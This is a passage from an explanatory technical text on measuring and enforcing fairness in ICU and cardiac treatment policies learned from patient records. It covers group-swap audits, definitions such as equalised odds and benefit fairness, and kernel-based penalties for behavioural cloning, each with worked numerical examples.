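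*Evaluating equitable care in the ICU* (Struja, Matos and colleagues, 2025) also used sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, but studied the effects of treatment rather than who received it. Across 19,419 admissions, it found no difference by race or ethnicity in how ventilation, dialysis or vasopressors affected survival. This suggests that doctors have no medical reason to use these treatments differently based on race itself, although 82% of the patients were White, so the study could have missed a modest difference. On average, the three treatments had no measurable benefit for survival, so it is hard to tell from these data whether a group that received fewer of them was worse off.

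### The group-swap audit

A team can check its own records with a *group-swap audit*, which uses behavioural cloning to measure bias. The team trains a clone on the men's records alone, runs it on the women's states, and compares the clone's treatment rate with the women's actual treatment rate. The clone's rate is an estimate of how often the same doctors would have treated men with the same recorded measurements as the women.

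Suppose doctors gave a vasopressor to 50% of men and 38% of women, and the men's clone gives 44% on the women's states. The 12-point gap then splits into two parts:

50 − 38 = (50 − 44) + (44 − 38)

The men's policy produced both the 50% and the 44%, so the first 6 points correspond to differences between men's and women's states. The 44% and the 38% are for the same states, so the other 6 points, which the recorded measurements don't explain, reflect a difference in how doctors treated men and women. Economists use the same arithmetic, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to study wage gaps.

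The example is easier to follow if there are only two states, low blood pressure and everything else:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share with low blood pressure | 50% | 40% |
| Treated, if blood pressure is low | 80% | 65% |
| Treated otherwise | 20% | 20% |
| Treated overall | 50% | 38% |

The men's clone gives 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 20 = 44% on the women's states. The whole unexplained gap comes from patients with low blood pressure, among whom women's rate is 15 points lower. An average over all states would hide this, so an audit should also report the gap for each kind of patient.

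The split depends on which group trains the clone. A clone trained on the women gives 0.5 × 65 + 0.5 × 20 = 42.5% on the men's states, which leaves 7.5 points unexplained instead of 6. Both figures are right, because the 6 points come from treating women as men were treated and the 7.5 from treating men as women were. The choice between them is arbitrary, so a team should report both.

Some practical details matter too:

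- The clone must learn from one group only. A clone trained on everyone, with sex deleted, would average the two groups' treatment and hide some of the gap.
- Sex can't be an input. In the men's records that column never changes, so the clone has no basis for reacting to a different value.
- The audit should use the clone's probabilities, not its most likely action. A greedy version of the men's clone would treat every woman with low blood pressure and no others. That comes to 40%, which makes the unexplained gap look like 2 points.
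- The team should first test the clone on men whom it left out of training. If it gives 47% where doctors treated 50%, an error of similar size could account for half of the unexplained gap.

### Why neither part settles the question

Doctors may have had good reasons for an unexplained gap in treatment that the record lacks, so the gap isn't necessarily due to prejudice. If more women than men had declined aggressive treatment, women would rightly receive fewer vasopressors than men with the same measurements. The 42 features that Jeong and colleagues chose for their sepsis data don't include limits on treatment, so an audit of those data would count the resulting gap as unexplained.

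Poor overlap between the groups is another possible cause. A clone trained on men's records has few examples of patients who weigh 45 kg, so its output for a woman of that weight is mostly extrapolation. A team can limit the comparison to states that are common in both groups, but the result then doesn't apply to the smallest women.

The explained part may also be unfair, because bias can affect what staff write down. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which physicians underestimated the pain of 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of other patients. If a doctor records a Black patient's pain as 5 when it is 7, and gives the usual dose for a 5, a clone trained on white patients would recommend the same dose. The audit would then count the lower dose as explained by a difference in state.

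The explained part of the gap can also include the results of earlier undertreatment. If undertreatment caused more women to go into shock, the audit would count the extra shock as a medical difference between men and women. *Sex-specific differences in risk factors and outcomes for long-term mechanical ventilation* covers more than 12,000 German hospital admissions, in which 33.7% of men and 31.2% of women went on to long-term ventilation. The difference disappeared after adjustment for risk factors, but the women had also received fewer relevant treatments early in their stay, and the adjustment doesn't show whether that was justified.

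Causal methods are meant to divide the explained part further. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) describes splitting a gap between groups into direct, indirect and spurious effects. In the vasopressor example, a direct effect would be doctors responding to a patient's sex itself. An indirect effect would run through something that sex influences, such as body weight. A spurious effect would come from a background factor, for instance if the women in the data happened to be older. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (2023) applies the same split to how much each group stands to benefit from a treatment, using respirator allocation as one example.

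The split is only as good as the causal diagram behind it, and drawing that diagram takes expert knowledge. *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data* (2026) lists this as a limitation, along with the need for data from which the effects can be estimated. People must also decide which pathways are acceptable. For example, a patient's lower body weight may justify a lower dose, but worse insurance does not.

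### An unfinished audit of sepsis care

Jeong and colleagues designed a group-swap audit for sepsis using two datasets. The first has 9,306 stays from MIMIC-IV, with hourly records from 24 hours before the presumed onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it. It includes only adults who first went to the medical intensive care unit, because surgical patients often develop sepsis for other reasons. The second has 54,594 patients with community-onset sepsis, which begins outside hospital, from the twelve hospitals of the Mass General Brigham network in New England. These records start when the patient arrives, so they could reveal differences in emergency care that MIMIC-IV would miss.

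The team planned to learn a policy from one group by cloning, adversarial imitation or inverse reinforcement learning, and then apply it to another. They wanted to compare men with women, Black with White patients, people with different insurance, and patients treated before and after a change in national guidelines. One proposed measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which grows as two sets of probabilities, p and q, move apart. It is never negative, so it would show a difference in treatment between two groups but not which group got more.

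The published results show how well the clones predicted doses but do not include the swap. A clone that chose among the 25 dose combinations scored 0.83 on AUROC, a ranking measure where chance is 0.5. Clones that predicted exact doses had typical errors of 0.68 standard deviations for fluid and 0.41 for vasopressors.

The audit needs a *calibrated* clone, meaning that among patients it gives a 60% chance of a treatment, about 60% should have received it. An AUROC of 0.83 is respectable, but it measures only how well the clone ranks patients. A clone could rank them perfectly and still put every probability 6 points too low, an error as large as the whole unexplained gap in the vasopressor example.

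Jeong and colleagues also plotted average doses over time. Women tended to get less vasopressor than men, while fluid doses were similar until late in the stay. Treatment patterns also differed by race. The plots don't adjust for severity or anything else, so they show only raw gaps, like the 12 points in the example, and not how much of each gap such factors explain.

The paper leaves measuring the distance between swapped and real policies to future work. The team had already proposed the comparison in two 2022 abstracts, *Identifying Disparities in Sepsis Treatment by Learning the Expert Policy* and *Identifying Disparities in Sepsis Treatment using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. No later version with those measurements seems to have appeared.

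### Comparing patients who would benefit equally

*Causal fairness assessment of treatment allocation with electronic health records* (Zhang, Richter and colleagues, 2024) audits a single treatment decision in heart disease. When the heart's arteries narrow, doctors can route blood around the blockage with bypass surgery or open the artery from inside with a catheter (PCI). Bypass surgery has better long-term results in most studies but costs more and requires a longer hospital stay. The study covered 21,213 patients at a New York hospital, of whom 6,077 had bypass surgery and 15,136 had PCI.

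Their standard is *principal fairness*, which the statisticians Imai and Jiang introduced. It sorts patients by what would happen to them under each treatment, and requires that, within each of the resulting groups, the chance of treatment not depend on the sensitive attribute. Here the outcome was a heart attack within a year, which gives four groups. The table shows the estimated share of each group that had a bypass:

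| When the patient would have a heart attack | Men | Women | Non-Black patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After neither treatment | 29.6% | 25.2% | 28.9% | 23.5% |
| Only after PCI | 24.5% | 16.8% | 22.7% | 15.4% |
| Only after a bypass | 26.5% | 28.1% | 27.2% | 26.0% |
| After either treatment | 34.0% | 32.7% | 35.3% | 26.6% |

The second row matters most, because those patients need the bypass to avoid a heart attack. In that row, women were 7.7 percentage points less likely than men to have the bypass (confidence interval 4.2 to 11.2), and Black patients were about 7 points less likely than others. The gap for women in the first row and the gaps for Black patients in the first and last rows were also statistically significant.

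Nobody can observe which row a patient belongs to, since each patient in the data had only one of the treatments. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate each patient's risk under both treatments and multiply the probabilities of the two outcomes that define a row. Suppose a patient has a 20% risk of a heart attack after a bypass and a 40% risk after PCI. The chance that this patient belongs in the second row, with no heart attack after a bypass but one after PCI, is 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%. They then average the probability of a bypass over all patients of one sex or race, weighting each patient by the chance of belonging to the row.

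Multiplying the two risks assumes that, given a patient's record, the outcome of one treatment carries no information about the outcome of the other. This is doubtful because a patient who is frail in some unrecorded way might do badly with both. If everyone who would have a heart attack after a bypass would also have one after PCI, the same two risks would give a 20% chance of the second row instead of 32%. No data can show which figure is right. The method also assumes that the record contains everything that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

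In a simulation, where the outcomes of both treatments are known, the method recovered 20-point gaps that the team had built in. On the real data, the results hardly changed when the team left out insurance and neighbourhood deprivation, perhaps because the rest of the record reflects them.

Oddly, in every column of the table, bypasses were least common among the patients who needed one to avoid a heart attack. Doctors may have been unable to tell who those patients were, or the estimated rows may not match real patients very well.

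Outcomes other than heart attacks also matter. A patient at high risk of dying in surgery might do better with PCI even if it left her with a higher risk of a heart attack, and the four rows don't reflect this. So although the gaps are good grounds for suspicion, some of the difference could be warranted. Zhang and colleagues say that the measure shouldn't be used to judge clinicians, who can't see the potential outcomes when they decide. A follow-up talk by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, *Causal Fairness for Decomposing Racial and Sex Disparities in Treatment Allocation*, examines the mechanisms behind such gaps.

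The team leaves sequences of decisions to future work, an extension that would be hard for sepsis. A single yes-or-no choice gives each patient two potential outcomes. A typical stay has about thirteen four-hour windows, and one such choice in each window gives 2¹³, or 8,192, possible courses of treatment, of which the record contains the outcome of only one.

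## Choosing a fairness requirement for decisions made in sequence

If an audit suggests that clinicians treated some groups unfairly, a research team has to decide what a fair policy would do instead. The many formal definitions of fairness can require different treatments for the same patients. Most were written for single decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, and applying them to a hospital stay with a dozen or more decisions raises further problems.

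### Four common definitions

In the table below, A is the treatment decision, Z is the sensitive attribute and Y is the true outcome, such as whether the patient would benefit from the treatment. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". Liu writes the first three definitions as independence statements, while counterfactual fairness is a causal statement about individual patients.

| Requirement | Formal statement | Meaning for a treatment |
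|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | A ⊥ Z | Men and women get the treatment at the same rate |
| Equalised odds | A ⊥ Z given Y | Men and women who would benefit get it at the same rate, and so do those who wouldn't |
| Calibration | Y ⊥ Z given A | The same share of treated men and treated women benefit, and the same share of untreated men and women would have |
| Counterfactual fairness | The probability of each A stays the same if Z is changed | Each patient would have had the same chance of treatment as a member of the other sex |

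*Equal opportunity* is the half of equalised odds that concerns patients who would benefit. The usual measure of it is the difference in equal opportunity, or DEO:

DEO = |P(A=1 | Z=1, Y=1) − P(A=1 | Z=0, Y=1)|

### A worked example

Suppose that 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would benefit from a drug, and that clinicians treat them as follows:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, of those who would benefit | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
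| Treated, of those who would not | 8 of 40 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Treated overall | 56% | 36% |

The DEO is 20 percentage points. Treating eight more of the women who would benefit raises their treatment rate to 80%, which satisfies equalised odds. The overall treatment rates still differ, at 56% for men and 44% for women, because fewer women need the drug.

Demographic parity would require the hospital to treat another twelve women. Only eight of the 56 untreated women would benefit, so if doctors couldn't tell which ones and chose at random, about ten of the twelve would get the drug without benefiting. The hospital would fail even a looser version of parity. Liu describes a rule from US employment law that one group's rate should be at least 0.8 times the other's, and here the ratio is 44/56, or 0.79.

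Parity also doesn't restrict which patients within each group get the drug. Doctors could satisfy it by choosing men carefully and women at random. In *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025) describe how this can reinforce prejudice in hiring. If a company hires underqualified women to equalise its rates, it may later cite their performance as a reason to hire more men.

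The main advantage of parity is that a team can check it without knowing who would have benefited. It suits treatments for which the groups' needs are known to be equal. A more useful version for intensive care compares patients with the same value of some legitimate factor, such as the SOFA score. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes this version, called *conditional statistical parity*.

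Calibration means that a recommendation is equally reliable for both groups, which matters to a doctor deciding whether to follow it. But it doesn't protect patients well from undertreatment. Suppose clinicians treated the same 24 women who would benefit but only four who wouldn't. About 86% of treated patients of each sex would then benefit, but 40% of the women who needed the drug would still go without it.

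These requirements also conflict. Once 80% of the women who would benefit get the drug, equalised odds holds, but 86% of treated men benefit and only 73% of treated women do. Imai and Jiang (2020) note in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* that parity, calibration and equalised odds generally can't all hold at once. If 60 of the women would benefit, the same number as men, treating both sexes at the men's rates would satisfy all three. The conflict comes from the difference in need, so a team should first find out whether that difference is real.

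### Counterfactual fairness and biological differences

Counterfactual fairness compares a patient with a hypothetical version of the same patient in another group. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* extends it to sequences by requiring, at every step t, that

P(Aₜ = a, had Z been z′) = P(Aₜ = a, with Z as it is)

for every action a and group z′. The hypothetical patient has the same background causes of illness, such as genes and luck, and has had the same treatments so far. The patient's measurements can differ wherever group membership affects them.

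The same paper gives an example from its opioid programme. Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions for cultural reasons, despite higher sensitivity to pain. A policy that doesn't use ethnicity may therefore give Hispanic patients less time with a counsellor. Suppose a patient reports her pain as 5 but would have reported 7 if she had belonged to another group. A counterfactually fair policy must give her the same chance of counselling whichever group she belongs to. This requirement is therefore suitable when a measurement is known to be wrong for one group.

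Counterfactual fairness is less suitable when the groups really do differ. A woman who weighs 60 kg might have weighed 75 kg as a man. Counterfactual fairness requires the policy to give each fluid dose with the same probability at both weights, even if the heavier patient needs more fluid. A path-specific version can exempt body weight if the team considers it acceptable for sex to affect treatment through weight. Ignoring group membership can also lower the average reward. In the paper's simulations, the policy with access to all the information earned the highest reward.

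The requirement also depends on a causal model that data can't fully confirm. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) argues that the necessary assumptions are too restrictive for many risk scores, because they either exclude important predictors, such as a person's history, or require a complete causal model.

Because past treatments are held fixed, a policy can be counterfactually fair without making up for earlier discrimination. If doctors withheld a vasopressor from a woman because of her sex and she went into shock, the hypothetical man she is compared with also went without the drug. The policy meets the requirement as long as it treats the two alike from then on.

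### Levelling down

Most fairness measures record only the gap between groups, so a policy can improve its score by making one group worse off. In the worked example, withholding the drug from twelve of the men who would benefit lowers the treatment rate among such men to 60%. The DEO falls to zero but no woman is better off, a result philosophers call *levelling down*.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that levelling down is harmful because it takes something valuable from one group without giving it to the other. The paper considers two possible defences. Strict egalitarians value equality above everything else, and levelling down might have indirect benefits later. Neither defence is very persuasive when the treatment is a drug that prevents deaths.

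If the drug is scarce and the hospital has only the 72 doses that now go to patients who would benefit, it could instead redistribute them, giving 43 to men and 29 to women. About 72% of each group would then get the drug, and the number of patients helped would stay the same.

Lowering a treatment rate can be an improvement if it spares patients a drug they don't need. A team should therefore report each group's treatment rate along with the gap between groups, and give separate figures for patients who would benefit from the drug and patients who wouldn't.

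### Equal treatment, equal value and equal outcomes

When decisions are made in sequence, a team can apply a fairness requirement to each action or to the policy as a whole. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) calls the first *action fairness*. A policy violates it if groups have unequal chances of receiving a treatment. *Value fairness* concerns how well the policy serves each group.

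Suppose that patients who get a treatment never worsen over the next four hours. Without it, 20% of group A and 40% of group B worsen. If a policy treats half of each group, 10% of group A and 20% of group B worsen. To lower group B's rate to 10%, the policy has to treat 75% of that group.

Equal value can require yet another treatment rate, because a policy's value includes everything in the reward. If worsening subtracts one point and the side effects of treatment subtract 0.04 points, treating half of group A gives a value of −0.12, and treating about 78% of group B gives the same value.

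A team could also want the treatment to benefit both groups equally. Treating half of each group prevents 10 cases of worsening per 100 patients in group A and 20 in group B. To equalise the benefit while still treating half of group A, the policy would have to treat only 25% of group B, the group at higher risk.

| What is equal | Treated in A | Treated in B | Worsen in A | Worsen in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
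| Treatment | 50% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Outcomes | 50% | 75% | 10% | 10% |
| Value, counting side effects | 50% | 78% | 10% | 9% |
| Benefit from treatment | 50% | 25% | 10% | 30% |

The difference in outcomes can also grow over a stay. A policy that treats a random half of each group in every four-hour window satisfies demographic parity at every decision. But if the risks stay the same from window to window and nobody recovers, 34% of group A and 59% of group B will have worsened after four windows.

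Liu argues for judging the policy as a whole, both for this reason and because a patient's survival doesn't show which individual actions were right. Liu therefore calculates a policy's value separately for each group, and says the policy satisfies demographic parity if the values are equal. Under this definition, a policy can treat groups differently at some steps if the differences cancel out in its overall value.

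However, the fairness of the result depends on the reward. Liu infers the reward from clinicians' decisions. If that reward reflects their prejudice, a policy could have equal value for both sexes while continuing to undertreat women. A reward based on survival avoids this problem, but if one group arrives much sicker, equal survival may be impossible without lowering survival in the other group.

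Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, compare how much each group's condition changes instead of where it ends up. In sepsis, the change could be the fall in SOFA score between admission and discharge. They divide any difference between groups into three parts: the direct effect of the policy's decisions, their delayed effect through later states, and the difference that would remain if the policy never treated anyone. In the example above, this third part is the difference between 20% and 40%. Their approach suits groups that start in different conditions, but the third part is hard to estimate when few patients go untreated.

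A team must also choose the period over which to measure fairness. Cimpean and colleagues calculate their measures over a window of past decisions. If the window is long, a month in which a hospital favoured men could cancel out a month in which it favoured women, but this wouldn't help the women in the first month. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) proposes "fairness shields", which override a program's decisions when necessary to keep the gap between groups within a set limit by the end of a period. In a hospital, a patient's treatment could then depend on who had been admitted earlier that month, which would be hard to justify to the patient.

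Equal group averages can also hide unequal treatment of similar individuals. In simulations of hiring and fraud detection, Cimpean and colleagues found that a policy could be fair to groups without being fair to individuals, and vice versa.

### Delayed effects of fairness rules

A fairness rule can harm the group it is meant to protect. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied this in a model of bank lending. Borrowers who repay a loan gain credit score and borrowers who default lose it. The average change in a group's score is

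Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(x) is the average change in score for those borrowers.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 75 points to an applicant's credit score and defaulting subtracts 150. Applicants with a 50% chance of repaying lose 37.5 points on average if they get a loan. A bank that lends to more of them to equalise approval rates across groups will lower their group's average score.

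Liu, Dean and colleagues proved that requiring equal lending rates or equal opportunity can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. Under a mild assumption, a bank that only maximises profit never causes a decline. They also found that fairness rules cause harm in fewer situations when the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay, because some of the extra loans then go to people who should have received them anyway.

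Lending differs from medicine, but the mechanism could be similar. In the worked example, the ten women who got an unnecessary drug would have its side effects and no benefit. But if medical records understate how ill women are, more of those ten would need the drug than the records suggest, and raising women's treatment rate would be less risky.

The model covers only one round of decisions. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) cites earlier work in which repeatedly enforcing demographic parity or equal opportunity sometimes widened gaps between groups, and even did worse than maximising utility. The paper proposes limiting the difference between groups' average scores instead. It proves that some simple policies that invest in raising scores can meet this requirement with little loss of overall performance.

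### Outcomes that treatment has changed

The hardest problem for medicine is finding the "true outcome" that equalised odds needs. A bank can treat an applicant's ability to repay as existing before its decision. A hospital records whether a patient died, but that outcome comes after treatment and depends partly on it.

Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women will die without a drug and survive with it. The rest will survive either way. Doctors give the drug to 40 of the men who need it, 20 of the women who need it and nobody else. Ten men and 30 women die.

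None of the patients who died had received the drug. If the team uses death to identify who needed it, the treatment rate among those patients is 0% for both sexes, so the DEO is zero. By this measure, treatment is perfectly fair, even though undertreatment killed three times as many women as men.

Among survivors, 44% of men and 29% of women received the drug. That gap doesn't prove undertreatment either, because it would be about the same if only 34 women had needed the drug and doctors had treated 80% of them, the same share as among men who needed it.

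Recorded outcomes can also make fair decisions look unfair. Imai and Jiang give the example of a judge who detains or releases people after arrest. Among people who would respond to detention in the same way, the judge detains equal shares of two racial groups. But among people who go on to commit a new crime, the judge had detained 60% of one group and 50% of the other. The rates differ because the first group includes more people who would offend whether or not they were detained, and the judge detains such people more often.

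Coston and colleagues replace the recorded outcome Y with Y⁰, the outcome that would have occurred without treatment. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) calls the resulting requirement, A ⊥ Z given Y⁰, *counterfactual equalised odds*. In the drug example, it compares treatment rates between men and women who would have died without the drug. The rates are 80% for men and 40% for women, which shows that women are undertreated.

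Coston and colleagues used synthetic data and records from a child welfare hotline to show that making a risk score fairer when measured by recorded outcomes can make it less fair when measured by counterfactual outcomes.

Nobody observes Y⁰ for a treated patient, so a team has to estimate it from similar patients who went untreated. This works only if the record includes everything that affected both the treatment decision and the outcome, and if every kind of patient had some chance of going untreated. Both conditions are doubtful in intensive care. Doctors act on signs they never record, and nearly all patients in severe shock get a vasopressor. With 25 possible dose combinations at each step, it is also unclear which one should count as "no treatment".

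Principal fairness, the standard used in the bypass surgery audit, depends on each patient's outcomes under both treatments. It requires even more information, and *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* proves that, in general, neither patient records nor experiments can determine whether a policy satisfies it.

*Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions* (2019) shows that the treatment rate among patients who would benefit can be calculated if we assume the treatment never harms anyone, and gives upper and lower bounds otherwise. That assumption may hold for an offer of extra help, but not for surgery or a vasopressor.

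The bank that never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid has a related problem, called *selective labels*. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that the equal-opportunity gap among approved applicants is always zero, since all of them were approved. Their method fills in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions, which introduces an error equal to the rejection rate times the model's average error on rejected applicants.

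The same arithmetic would apply to a model that predicts which untreated patients would have benefited. In the worked example, clinicians left 44% of men and 64% of women untreated. If the model's estimate of the share of these patients who would have benefited was ten percentage points too low for both sexes, it would understate need by 6.4 points for women but only 4.4 points for men.

Judging the whole policy doesn't remove this problem. Liu's version of equalised odds requires a policy's value to be independent of the sensitive attribute among patients with the same outcome at the end of the stay. Suppose the only reward is 100 for survival, without discounting. Every survivor then scores 100 and everyone else scores 0, so men and women with the same outcome always score the same, however unequally doctors treated them.

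### Comparing patients by expected benefit

*Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* proposes *benefit fairness*, a requirement based on what doctors could have known when they made the decision. Patients with the same expected benefit must have the same chance of treatment, regardless of group. The expected benefit is how much treatment would increase a patient's chance of survival, estimated from the record.

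The paper illustrates this with a cancer operation. Severity runs from 0 to 1, and the operation raises a patient's chance of survival by a third of their severity, for both men and women. Surgeons operate on everyone with a severity above 0.5, without considering sex. Because the men are sicker on average, the surgeons operate on 75% of men and 25% of women.

Of the patients whose lives the operation would save, the surgeons operate on seven-eighths of the men and half of the women. Their rule therefore violates both equal opportunity and principal fairness. But doctors can't identify those patients in advance, and changing the rule without changing the number of operations would save fewer lives. This is a strong argument against using equal opportunity alone when groups differ in how ill they are.

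Benefit fairness can still allow very unequal results. In the earlier example with groups A and B, suppose the groups are the same size and only half of all patients can be treated. The policy that prevents the most harm gives all the treatment to group B. Nobody in group B worsens, but 20% of group A does. This policy satisfies benefit fairness because patients with the same expected benefit get the same treatment.

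The difference in benefit may itself be unfair. In the cancer example, the women are less ill because regular screening finds their cancer earlier. The paper's fictional clinicians consider this difference unfair, so they recalculate each woman's benefit as if she had the severity she would have had as a man. Men and women then get surgery at equal rates. However, a woman with a severity of 0.4 gets an operation that improves her chance of survival by 13 points, while a man with a severity of 0.7 doesn't get one that would improve his by 23 points. The adjustment would make more sense if past discrimination had harmed the group with the lower expected benefit.

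The paper also applies benefit fairness to 50,827 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV, of whom 10.6% went on a ventilator. Women were less likely than men to be ventilated at every level of estimated benefit. When the team reassigned the same number of ventilators by benefit, the part of the gap due directly to sex fell from 1.6 percentage points to 0.1. Men still got slightly more ventilation, mainly because they were sicker.

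These figures measure benefit only by the effect on blood oxygen in the first three hours. They also assume that a handful of variables, including age, SOFA score and breathing rate, capture every reason for ventilating a patient. The result therefore suggests a possible bias but does not prove one.

### Matching the requirement to the question

The right requirement depends on what a team wants to know and what it can find out.

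| Question | Requirement | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Do equally ill patients get the treatment equally often? | Demographic parity at each level of severity | A measure of severity that is accurate for every group |
| Do patients who need the treatment get it? | Counterfactual equalised odds | What would have happened without treatment |
| Is a recommendation equally reliable for each group? | Calibration | Which patients benefit |
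| Would this patient's treatment change if only their group did? | Counterfactual fairness | A causal model of how group membership affects the record |
| Do patients with the same prospects get the same chance? | Benefit fairness | The effect of treatment on each kind of patient |
| Does the whole course of treatment serve each group equally well? | Equal value | A reward, and a reliable estimate of the policy's value |

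For a sepsis policy cloned from MIMIC, parity at each level of severity is the easiest requirement to check, since it needs only recorded states and actions. It is a reasonable first test of single decisions, but it can miss earlier undertreatment that made patients sicker. To detect this harm, a team has to compare whole courses of treatment, using a reward that doesn't come from the clinicians' decisions.

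## Adding a fairness penalty to behavioural cloning

Once a research team has chosen a fairness requirement, the simplest way to impose it on a behavioural clone is to change what training minimises. Penalised cloning adds a second term to the usual cloning loss, L(θ), and minimises

L(θ) + λ · D(θ)

where D(θ) measures how strongly the policy's actions depend on the sensitive attribute. The team chooses λ, which sets the weight of the penalty. If λ is 0, the result is the ordinary clone.

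Training needs each patient's sex or ethnicity to calculate D, but the finished policy doesn't need it as an input. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, point out that this is useful where the law forbids a model to use the attribute, as EU law does for gender in insurance pricing. Without sex as an input, a penalised policy has to close the gap by relying less on proxies for sex, such as body weight. Body weight also matters for dosing, so closing the gap may make doses less suitable.

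### How the penalty changes treatment rates

Consider a hospital with equal numbers of men and women, whose records are otherwise alike. Clinicians gave a drug to 60% of the men and 40% of the women. To keep the algebra short, let the loss be the squared error in each group's treatment rate, and let D be g², where g is the gap between the policy's two rates. By symmetry, the policy treats a share 0.5 + g/2 of men and 0.5 − g/2 of women. Each rate is (0.2 − g)/2 away from the clinicians' rate, so training minimises

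((0.2 − g)/2)² + λg²

Setting the derivative to zero gives g = 0.2/(1 + 4λ). The last column of the table shows the gap if training uses the usual log loss instead.

| λ | Men treated | Women treated | Gap in points | Gap with log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 20 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 55% | 45% | 10 | 13 |
| 1 | 52% | 48% | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 50.5% | 49.5% | 1 | 2 |

The penalty contains no information about which group clinicians treated correctly, so it moves both groups towards the average. If 60% was the right rate for everyone, a λ of 1 cuts the women's shortfall from 20 points to 12 but creates a shortfall of 8 points for the men, so the total is still 20.

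The smaller group's rate moves further, because that group has less weight in the loss. If men make up 70% of the patients, a λ of 1 lowers their rate by 5 points and raises the women's by nearly 12. A very large λ brings both rates to 54%. A team that was confident in the men's rate could hold it fixed and penalise only the women's distance from it, but it would need other evidence for that confidence, such as research on who benefits from the drug.

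A more serious problem is that the greedy rule, which always recommends the most likely action, still treats every man and no woman. However large λ is, the men's probability of treatment stays slightly above 50% and the women's slightly below it. Training can't penalise this directly, because it works by small adjustments and a recommendation changes only when a probability crosses 50%. A team should therefore measure the gap in the recommendations a hospital would use.

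A squared gap can also enforce other fairness requirements. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022) uses one for equal opportunity and applies it separately at each step of a sequence.

### From covariance to FairCOCCO

A squared gap suits an attribute with two groups and a yes-or-no treatment. It has no obvious equivalent for age, which takes many values, or for a dose. Liu and colleagues developed FairCOCCO for such cases and presented it at a NeurIPS workshop in 2022. It is named after the conditional cross-covariance operator, which extends ordinary covariance.

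Let A be 1 if a patient gets the drug and 0 otherwise, and let Z be 1 for men and 0 for women. Their covariance is

Cov(A, Z) = E[AZ] − E[A]E[Z]

In the example with equal groups, the covariance is 0.30 − 0.50 × 0.50, or 0.05. Dividing by the two standard deviations, both 0.5, gives a correlation of 0.2. Two yes-or-no variables with zero covariance are independent.

This isn't true of age. If doctors see equal numbers of thirty-, fifty- and seventy-year-olds, and give the drug to 40% of the youngest group, 60% of the middle group and 40% of the oldest, the covariance between age and treatment is zero because the rise from thirty to fifty cancels the fall from fifty to seventy. But the covariance between treatment and the squared distance from age fifty isn't zero. A thorough measure would have to check many such transformations of age, and of the treatment too if it is a dose.

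A *kernel*, which is a function that measures how similar two values are, makes it possible to check a very large set of transformations at once. Liu and colleagues use the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The cross-covariance operator Σ contains the covariance E[f(A)g(Z)] − E[f(A)]E[g(Z)] for every pair of functions f and g in the set that the kernel defines. With a Gaussian kernel, the set is rich enough that all these covariances are zero only if A and Z are independent. Liu and colleagues then rescale the operator, much as correlation rescales covariance:

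V_AZ = Σ_AA^(−1/2) Σ_AZ Σ_ZZ^(−1/2)

Kernel penalties for fairness predate FairCOCCO. *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) penalised a similar measure, with and without rescaling, to make predictions independent of a sensitive attribute. FairCOCCO adds a conditional version that works with any model trained by gradient descent, including neural networks.

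Equalised odds needs the conditional version, because it compares people with the same true outcome Y. The formula is

V_AZ|Y = V_AZ − V_AY V_YZ

which removes the part of the association between treatment and group that Y accounts for. Ordinary correlations show how this works. In the earlier example where 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would benefit from a drug, clinicians treated 56% of the men and 36% of the women. Treatment has a correlation of 0.20 with sex and 0.52 with benefit, and benefit has a correlation of 0.20 with sex. This leaves 0.20 − 0.52 × 0.20, or about 0.10. If eight more of the women who would benefit get the drug, equalised odds holds, and the same calculation gives 0.12 − 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.

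To estimate the measure from N records, a program does the following:

1. It uses the kernel to compare every pair of records, which gives an N × N table of similarities for the treatment, another for the attribute and another for the outcome.
2. It centres each table so that every row and column averages zero. Call the result G.
3. It calculates R = G(G + εN·I)⁻¹ for each table, where I is the identity matrix and ε is 0.0001, a small number that keeps the inversion stable.
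4. It multiplies the R tables together and adds up the diagonal of the result, which is the *trace*, or Tr.

The unconditional measure is Tr[R_A R_Z]. It is large when records that are similar in treatment also tend to be similar in the sensitive attribute. The conditional measure is

Tr[R_A R_Z̈ − 2R_A R_Z̈ R_Y + R_A R_Y R_Z̈ R_Y]

where Z̈ is the attribute paired with the outcome. The pairing ensures that, in theory, a value of zero means conditional independence.

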